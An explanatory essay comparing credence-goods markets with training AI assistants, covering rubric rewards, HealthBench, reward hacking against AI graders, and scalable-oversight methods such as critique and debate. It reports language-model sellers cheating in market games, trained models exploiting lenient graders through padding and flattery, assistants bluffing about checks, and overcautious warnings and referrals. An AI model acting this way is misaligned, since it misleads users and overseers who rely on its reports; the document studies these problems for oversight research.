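Dulleck and colleagues tested both, along with reputation and competition, on 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a major or a minor problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while the minor treatment cost 2 and solved only a minor one. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. The seller then learned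 what the problem was, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

The researchers ran all 16 combinations of the four institutions. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

| Institution | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
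| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Ruled out | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |

Liability was by far the most effective, but the experiment enforced it perfectly, because sellers could not choose too small a treatment. Real liability is weaker, because a patient may be unable to prove in court that the pain is still there, and the outcome may depend partly on what the patient did. Buyers also paid more under liability, an average of 7.8 points instead of 7.1.

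In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller could charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, earn 4 points on either, and have no reason to choose the wrong one. But only about 4% of posted prices gave sellers the same profit on both treatments. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which yield 4 points on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one. At these prices, a seller who has to bill truthfully earns more by undertreating.

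When sellers could build a reputation, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before but didn't know how that seller had treated others. More buyers traded, and overcharging fell from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible, but undertreatment did not fall. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had large effects. Those experiments used an experience good. Every buyer needed the high quality and so always detected cheating, which meant that bad service reliably led to a bad reputation.

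Competition cut prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but it didn't improve their treatment.

### Second opinions, separate roles and professional norms

A second opinion helps only if the second expert is likely to be more honest than the first. In a model by Sülzle and Wambach, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, the same market can settle into different states. If every mechanic recommends the expensive repair, a customer learns nothing from a second visit, so customers accept the first recommendation and cheating stays profitable. In the other states, enough customers seek a second opinion that mechanics don't cheat every time.

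Another approach is to separate diagnosis from treatment. A doctor who prescribes a drug but doesn't sell it earns nothing from prescribing too much. Separating them is harder with car repairs, because a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault can often fix it at little extra cost. In one laboratory experiment, separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain was not statistically significant.

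Separating diagnosis from treatment can also give the diagnosing expert a reason to be careful. In a model by Bester and Dahm, the client pays the same total for a cheap treatment whether they report success or failure, so they have no reason to lie. The report only changes how the two experts split the payment. Out of €100, for example, the diagnosing expert might get €60 if the client reports success and €40 if the client reports failure, and the treating expert gets the rest. The contract depends on the client noticing when a cheap treatment fails.

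Some experts are honest even without institutions. In the laboratory market that had none, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment throughout, although cheating would have paid more. In other experiments, experts who had made a non-binding promise cheated less, and medical students showed more concern for patients than other students did. But training doesn't always help. In the laboratory, professional car mechanics supplied more unnecessary repairs than other participants, possibly because of rules of thumb they had learned on the job.

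### Client ratings when diagnosis is uncertain

Buyers in the 2011 market couldn't share their experiences. *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zíka, 2021) reports an online experiment with 297 experts and 324 buyers in which some buyers could. Experts advised buyers to buy the expert's service or use a cheaper do-it-yourself option. Experts earned more by selling the service, but buyers with a low need were better off without it. In half of the versions, buyers gave the expert a rating of satisfied, neutral or unsatisfied, and the next buyer saw the latest rating. The table shows how often experts advised low-need buyers to buy the service anyway.

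| | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis always right, service always works | 19.6% | 6.0% |
| Diagnosis right 75% of the time | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Service works 67% of the time | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Taken together, the three comparisons show a statistically significant reduction (p = 0.045), but none of them does on its own. Experts also had to commit to their advice before anyone had rated them, so the experiment measures whether they behaved better because they expected to be rated. It can't show what experts would learn from their ratings.

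They might have learned the wrong lesson from those ratings. When diagnosis was certain, a buyer who had purchased an unnecessary service was 71 percentage points more likely to give an "unsatisfied" rating. When diagnosis could be wrong, buyers gave experts the benefit of the doubt, and "satisfied" was the most common rating even after an unnecessary purchase. When the service could fail by chance, buyers blamed the expert for bad luck, and a failure made an "unsatisfied" rating 27 points more likely. Later buyers still relied on the ratings and were about 60 points more likely to consult an expert rated "satisfied" than one rated "unsatisfied". Overall, ratings made no significant difference to what buyers earned.

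### Ratings outside the laboratory

Businesses have good reason to care about ratings. Schniter and colleagues cite one study in which an extra Yelp star was associated with 9% more revenue, and another in which negative feedback reduced eBay sellers' later sales. It is less clear whether such incentives make experts more honest. In a field experiment with car mechanics, the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve their recommendations. But *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) summarises a field experiment on repair services by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers but letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not. Ratings may work better for repairs than for medicine because customers can report the price and whether the device works.

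Patients have less information to judge by. Suppose a patient with a cold wants antibiotics, which do nothing against the virus. A doctor who prescribes them may get a good rating because the patient got what they asked for and then recovered. A doctor who refuses may get a worse rating despite giving better care. In an audit study in China, pairs of test patients visited the same doctor, and doctors prescribed antibiotics less often to the patient who showed some knowledge of them. This suggests that doctors respond to what patients know. The study varied patients' knowledge, so it can't show how much doctors prescribe to please patients or whether highly rated doctors provide better care.

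Candour doesn't always lower an expert's ratings, though. One study found that patients were more satisfied when their doctors disclosed uncertainty. This is a correlation, and doctors who admit uncertainty usually still offer a plan, which may matter more to patients than the admission.

### Language models as the experts

Erlei ran a single-round version of the 2011 market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When Claude played both buyers and sellers, buyers always traded with liability and never without it. As a seller with no stated goal, Claude often planned to cheat, but when told to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller, it mostly chose the right treatment.

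Human buyers were wary of Claude too. Without any institution, 66% approached human sellers, but only 44–50% approached a Claude seller instructed to maximise its own payoff. Under liability, about 77% approached each kind of seller.

Erlei then let human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. When buyers could see that goal, the share who chose a self-interested Claude seller fell from 53% to 11%. Without liability or verifiability, groups earned 74% of their maximum income when the goals were visible and 52% when they were hidden.

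In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both roles over 16 rounds. The table compares how often sellers undertreated major problems in markets with competition. The figures for people come from the 2011 experiment.

| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
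| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the combined payoff | 6% | 3% |

The goal sellers were given mattered far more than reputation. GPT-5.1 buyers did little to discipline cheating sellers, since they kept buying as long as prices were low. Honest sellers told to maximise the combined payoff charged so little that they lost money on average.

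These experiments do not show that the models cheat ordinary users by default. Even the sellers with no stated goal were told to act as a participant, find a strategy for the game and remember that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. Every model seller also received a perfect diagnosis, so the experiments test what a model does with knowledge it has, whereas an assistant answering a tax question may not know the rule.

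### Where the analogy fails

Training on approval can make an assistant behave like a dishonest expert, because it reinforces whatever raters approve of. But a dentist who recommends an unnecessary filling knows, or could easily find out, that the tooth is healthy, and earns money from the filling. An assistant that misstates a tax rule may never have had the right answer and gains nothing from the wrong one. It is more like the mechanics who may have learned to over-repair through habit than like a deliberate fraudster.

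The three kinds of cheating have rough counterparts in an assistant's answers. Leaving out an exception that applies to the user is like undertreatment. Pages of unnecessary warnings, or a needless referral to a specialist, are like overtreatment. Claiming to have checked the current rules without doing so is like overcharging, because the assistant gets credit for work it hasn't done.

Equal pay for either repair can keep a mechanic honest because the mechanic already knows which one is right and can recommend it without losing money. If a developer gave every answer the same reward, the assistant would have no incentive to bluff, but it would also learn nothing about which answers are right. Training has to reward correct answers more, so someone or something has to identify them.

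### What a developer can copy

Separating roles carries over well to training AI assistants. A developer can let users judge an answer's tone and pay an accountant, who gains nothing from pleasing the user, to judge whether the tax rule is right. Second opinions also carry over if they are independent, but a second model trained on the same ratings may approve the same errors.

For an AI assistant, the direct counterpart of verifiability is a log of the sources it opened and the tests it ran. A developer can use the log to withhold credit for checks that never happened. But the log doesn't show whether the assistant chose the right sources or understood them, just as getting the old parts back from a mechanic doesn't show that the car needed new ones.

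Training can partly reproduce liability by penalizing errors that a later check finds. In the earlier tax example, where users caught 30% of errors, a bluff received an average approval of 0.79 and an admission of doubt received 0.60. Suppose an accountant checks a random 5% of the confident answers, and the developer subtracts L points for each wrong one. Since 70% of the bluffs are wrong, the average penalty per bluff is 0.05 × 0.7 × L, or 0.035L. This penalty outweighs the bluff's 0.19 advantage in approval when L is above 0.19 / 0.035, or about 5.4 points.

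Such a penalty can also make an assistant too cautious. Dulleck and colleagues point out that experts have a reason to overtreat when they can be sued for doing too little and their diagnosis is imperfect. An assistant that loses points only for missing a danger would learn to send everyone to a doctor, so the developer needs to penalise unnecessary referrals too.

Professional norms resemble the goals that a developer writes into an assistant's instructions or rewards in training. Erlei's experiments suggest that such goals can have a large effect when the model has the right answer. But the goals can't supply a tax rule that the model hasn't learned.

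Reputation is the least useful mechanism to copy when designing a training signal for credence tasks. User ratings already work like a reputation, and users miss the same errors that clients miss.

Damages, fines, lost customers and the loss of a licence affect only a person or a company. They can deter a mechanic who has never been to court, because the mechanic can imagine being sued. Reward training changes an assistant only through the rewards and penalties that the developer actually applies. Legal liability can still improve the assistant's answers indirectly, if the company hires the accountant to avoid paying damages.

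## Expert graders and written criteria

An accountant can catch a wrong tax answer that a freelancer would accept, but training produces far more answers than an accountant can read. Suppose a developer trains on 3,500 questions and the assistant writes 16 answers to each. Reading all 56,000 answers at two minutes each would take almost 1,900 hours, and the next pass would take just as long. Developers therefore ask experts to write a rubric for each question in advance, listing what a good answer contains, and an AI model checks the answers against it.

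If the accountant charges $150 an hour and spends 20 minutes writing a rubric for each question, each rubric costs $50 and all 3,500 cost $175,000. Judging the answers by hand at the same rate would cost $5 each, or $280,000 for a single pass. The rubrics can be reused for any number of passes, at least until the tax rules change.

### From criteria to a reward

A man on blood-pressure tablets might ask whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. A pharmacist writes four criteria for the answer and assigns points to each, with negative points for a dangerous mistake. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points.

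Suppose one answer tells a user that ibuprofen is fine with his blood-pressure tablets and that a heat pack will help too. Another tells him that some blood-pressure tablets can harm the kidneys when taken with ibuprofen, so he should check with a pharmacist first.

| Criterion | Points | Confident error | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when combined with some blood-pressure tablets | +5 | 0 | 5 |
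| Asks which tablets he takes, or tells him to check with a pharmacist first | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests a way to ease the pain without ibuprofen | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | −6 | 9 |

Dividing by the 11 points available gives a reward of −0.55 for the confident error and 0.82 for the cautious answer. A bare "ask your pharmacist" would get 4 points, or 0.36, so the reward also encourages explaining the risk. If users had rated the answers, the confident error might well have scored highest, since lay people approved most of the low-accuracy medical answers in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

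The grader needs much less medical knowledge than the pharmacist, because it only has to recognise whether an answer contains the warning. The pharmacist has already established that the warning is correct.

### HealthBench

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test AI answers about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

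Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the HealthBench physicians on 34 standard criteria. Two physicians usually judged each case, and the verdicts were split in 22.5% of cases. By HealthBench's own measure, agreement between two physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between a physician and an AI grader.

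The AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. This measure gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it misses, and a perfect score is 1. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more, though it explained only about 3% of the variation. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high for questions that were ambiguous or left out relevant facts as for clear questions,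 whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts, such as the name of the man's tablets. But real users leave such facts out, and an assistant trained only on complete questions might not learn to ask for them.

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On the hardest conversations, they scored 0% and 46.2%. But average scores can hide unreliable answers, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance was about a third lower.

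The successor, HealthBench Professional, uses questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Doctors who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) lists length-adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6-sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning.

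The doctors' low score could mean that their answers were worse, or only that they left out points a rubric lists. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison that favours the first explanation. A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, including on accuracy. But OpenAI built the benchmark, ran the panel and makes the models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

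### Law and finance

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) did something similar for law and finance in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion might take points off for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. In late 2025, the best models scored 0.39 on the hard finance tasks and 0.37 on the hard legal ones. Models often made inaccurate judgements, or reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning.

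Other experts who checked the rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but applying the criteria was harder. When two experts graded the same answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 out of 1. For example, lawyers can agree that an answer should explain a deadline but disagree about whether a particular answer does. Two OpenAI models agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.60, and a small Anthropic model somewhat less, at 0.54.

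Akyürek and colleagues used these rubrics to test models. The training experiments below cover medicine and science, so it is not yet known whether training on rubrics would improve legal or financial advice as much.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, graded the answers during training. In the rubric versions described below, the grader read the criteria and gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better in the main experiments than adding up fixed points.

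| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| AI grader's score, without further guidance | 23.9% |
| AI grader's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by an AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by an AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

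Most of the gain came from giving the grader something to check against. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those an AI derived from reference answers, which suggests that an expert could write one good answer and have a model write the criteria. The expert's answer still matters, because AI-written rubrics did worse without a reference answer.

In their main comparisons, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers in both training and testing. This is an important weakness, because a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also do well on the test.

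It also left out the most relevant comparison, because none of these versions learned from people's preferences. *JudgmentBench* (2026) explains that researchers have rarely been able to compare preferences with rubrics in expert fields because they lacked data in which the same experts had done both on the same tasks, and it supplies such data. For now, the main argument for rubrics over preferences on credence tasks is that lay raters miss errors. An expert who compares two answers could catch those errors too, but has to read new answers whenever the developer needs new comparisons.

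Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one project got better results by combining correctness checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone.

### Answers written to satisfy the list

The ibuprofen rubric has no criterion about the dose, because the pharmacist who wrote it didn't think of one. An answer could earn all 11 points by warning about the kidneys, recommending a pharmacist and suggesting a heat pack, even if it then gave a dangerously high dose for anyone who decides to take ibuprofen anyway.

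Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this problem after training models on medical and scientific questions. They had three leading AI models compare medical answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

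A likely reason is that about 90% of the points depended on whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or on leaving something out. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

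The evidence is correlational, and all the verdicts came from AI models. The training rubrics came from an automated system and had no negative points, so expert-written rubrics might do better. But in HealthBench, which physicians wrote, 76% of the points reward a response for including something.

Useful negative criteria are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed their negative criteria, the model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that it is hard for an AI to write useful ones because doing so requires anticipating the mistakes a model will make. A pharmacist who has read a few dozen of the assistant's wrong answers can anticipate these mistakes better, and can add criteria as new ones appear.

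A developer can detect padding by watching the length of answers. HealthBench Professional comes with a correction for it:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is in characters, the score runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the size of the penalty. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* applied the correction to HealthBench Hard with c = 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 points out of 100. The correction lowered the score of KMed-31B, a medical model that wrote about 4,100 characters per answer, from roughly 42 to 25. It raised the score of GPT-5.6-sol, which wrote about 1,700, from roughly 39 to 41, putting it ahead of KMed-31B. The correction also penalises answers that are long for a good reason.

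Another precaution is to randomly remove some of the rubric's criteria at every training step, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. This makes it harder for the model to learn a template that satisfies the whole list, but it doesn't supply criteria that the expert forgot.

The total score can also rise while important answers get worse. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a healthcare model trained to stop leaving out required points. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601 but fell by 0.252 on the cases that got worse, and the developers discarded that version. Removing repetitive template text from the training examples and shortening the training then raised the score to 0.634.

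Weighting criteria by importance doesn't guarantee that a model learns the important points first. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three models on five difficult clinical cases. The models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. The critical criteria may be harder to meet, and five cases is a small sample, but developers should still report results on critical criteria separately.

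### Graders that give credit too easily

Even a complete rubric produces wrong scores if the grader misapplies it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, with the three leading models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B about 5%.

The gap widened during training. The researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and measured how often all three leading models rejected that judgment. That share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the medical grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the better grader. Training had taught the assistant to write answers that the weaker grader wrongly accepted, just as training on people's ratings can teach it to make errors that they miss.

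The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for partly met criteria, treated implied statements as explicit, or accepted related statements in place of the required ones. For example, a grader might give credit for the kidney warning when the answer mentioned only that painkillers can have side effects. Short criteria with one requirement each should make such mistakes less likely.

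Models can also get higher scores from a grader through style. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the known tricks, and describes a test environment in which researchers deliberately bias the grader to see how models learn to exploit the bias during training.

The grader may also make the same factual errors as the assistant, especially if both come from the same company. This does little harm when a criterion states the correct fact, but a criterion such as "contains no false statements" gives the grader no facts to check against. Comparing graders from different companies will reveal some of these errors, but not those that all the graders share. Developers should therefore audit the AI grader as they would human raters, using experts' verdicts on the assistant's latest answers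 as gold labels. A growing gap between the grader's scores and the experts' means that training is exploiting the grader's errors.

### Written principles without an expert

An AI model can also grade answers on its own, without an expert's rubric. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a short list of general principles, such as preferring the more honest or less harmful answer, and an AI model uses them to choose between two answers. Its choices then replace human ratings in training the assistant.

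Using an AI to grade answers against written principles is cheap and covers requests that no expert has seen. Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is harder with the unwritten preferences of thousands of annotators. The AI grader can apply some of the principles without specialist knowledge, such as by checking whether the assistant flatters the user or claims certainty after admitting that it lacks the facts.

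For the ibuprofen question, however, "prefer the more accurate answer" helps only if the grader already knows about the risk to the kidneys, which the developer assumes without checking. The model did worse when Gunjal and colleagues replaced their question-specific rubrics with one generic list, which included a criterion that the response contain correct information.

Letting the grader write its own criteria doesn't reliably solve this. In *C2* (2026), a judging model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself. After training with examples of both helpful and misleading criteria, one small model matched a version that used criteria from a model four times its size. *Open Rubric System* (2026) keeps more control by having the grader reason under a "meta-rubric", a set of written rules for judging. Such methods can help a grader use what it knows, but they don't add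 to its knowledge. The experiments with user corrections also showed that AI judges have trouble recognising when an answer has fixed a fault.

Expert rubrics are limited too, because an expert must know the answer and have time to write it down. An expert can do this for the ibuprofen question and for most tax rules. For the council planner's question about schools in 2045, an expert could award points for using the latest birth figures and stating the uncertainty, but could not say whether 70% was the right forecast. An assistant trained on that rubric would learn to write forecasts that look careful to a planner but might be no more accurate than before.

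## When no available grader knows the answer

Nobody can yet answer the council planner's question about schools in 2045. Experts could answer other questions, such as whether a long program is free of security holes, but only after weeks of work. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI on such tasks "scalable oversight". Some of their methods make an answer easier to judge by having an AI criticise it, argue against it or divide it into parts. Others train the assistant on problems with checkable answers and rely on what it learns carrying over to problems whose answers can't be checked.

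### Critiques

An AI critic reads a question and an answer, then lists the faults it finds and the passage where each one occurs. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which complaints are justified. This helps when confirming a fault is easier than finding it. The planner might never notice that a forecast had counted one year's births twice, but could confirm it in a minute once a critic pointed to the line.

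In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, on code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they sometimes didn't know the software library it used. To be sure which bugs were present, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones and describe them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than reviewers working alone. Reviewers who started from its comments also wrote more complete reviews than those without help. But CriticGPT reported bugs that didn't exist, and reviewers didn't delete all of these false reports. Reviewers made more false complaints with its help than alone, but fewer than CriticGPT did.

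McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would lead to a better assistant, because training one to find out would have cost too much.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the model it supervises. AI judges had to decide whether a stronger model's programs and puzzle solutions were correct. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and the stronger model's defence of it. Adding a critic raised the judges' macro F1 scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

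In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to tell whether these conditions or the models' general ability explain the difference. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit.

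The successful critics also made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, the error that matters most in training. The approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right ones as before.

### Two AIs before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more adversarial method, debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for different answers, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. On the planner's question, one AI would argue that the town will need two schools, and the other that it will need only one. They hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because the opponent could expose false claims.

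Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the stories, but the judges could not. Debaters could quote from the text, and software marked the quotations that matched it. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing was right half the time. In one comparison condition, judges had no help. In another, they questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases.

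| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, while making the single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they defended the true answer, but it helped the single adviser more when defending the false one.

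These judges lacked a text, but the debaters could show them the relevant parts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. They used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on every set. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the judge couldn't see the text, and gave a small advantage or none on the other questions.

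The same experiments included an adviser that could choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant does. It convinced judges just as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Training on such verdicts would reinforce whatever answers the assistant already tended to give. Judges were much better at recognising the wrong choices when the adviser had an opponent.

Newer experiments have tested people who lack knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.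 The share of all judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. With a single adviser, again assigned to either side, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is because the judges started below chance. Abandoning their beliefs and tossing a coin would have taken them from 41% to 50%, about half the improvement. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate produced no further gain.

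Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used AI models as judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a debate format tested on human judges will work with AI judges.

### Dividing an answer into parts

A long answer may be too much to judge at once even if most of its parts are easy to check. The planner's forecast depends on birth figures, the capacity of the existing schools, some arithmetic and an assumption about how many families will move to the town. Separate checkers could look up the birth figures, confirm the capacities and redo the arithmetic. The assumption about migration would remain uncertain, but the planner would know that the forecast's reliability depended on it.

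Checking only a few parts of an answer isn't enough. If it depends on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right about 60% of the time.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach on fact-checking. Their AI system split a sentence from a Gemini answer into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the evidence it found, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The raters were crowdworkers not selected for fact-checking skill. On the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with about 60% for the AI's own verdicts.

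Raters who saw only the search results and quotations reached 73.3%. None of the other displays produced a significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had judged wrongly. Showing them one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", a kind of one-round debate, didn't help either.

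The benefit also disappeared as raters gained practice. During the project, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who measured the benefit only once could have kept using a display that now lowered accuracy.

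When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, but the claim must still meet a list of legal requirements, which divides the decision into parts that can be checked separately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps reviewers check these requirements. Reviewers with the assistant found at least as large a share of the defects as those without it on six of seven requirements, and were at least as precise on all seven. They sometimes relied on it too much, but still caught most of its mistakes.

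Dividing an answer into parts can also hide an error in the whole answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied solutions to difficult science problems that reached the right result by a shortcut. For example, a solution might repeatedly halve an interval to close in on a number when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a checker looking for wrong steps finds no error. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to find such shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. A school forecast could likewise contain correct figures and sums but use a method that makes no sense for a town with a new railway station.

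### Help that informs and help that persuades

All these methods give the judge more to read, much of it from an AI. The judge may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI did better on difficult questions than either they or the AI did alone. This early success is hard to interpret because people could have achieved it without catching any of the AI's errors. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70%, while the AI is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, they will be right on the first 40% and on 75% of the other 60%, for an accuracy of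 85%.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found signs of this strategy. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. The opposite would be more likely if careful questioning had exposed the AI's errors, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The strategy provides no oversight when questions go beyond what the person knows.

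Recchia and colleagues then asked 106 people questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Few had relevant knowledge. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. Neither group did better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

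Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several said they concluded the AI was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. GPT-4 also suggested research questions, but when its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Better guidance might have worked, and this experiment didn't test a full debate.

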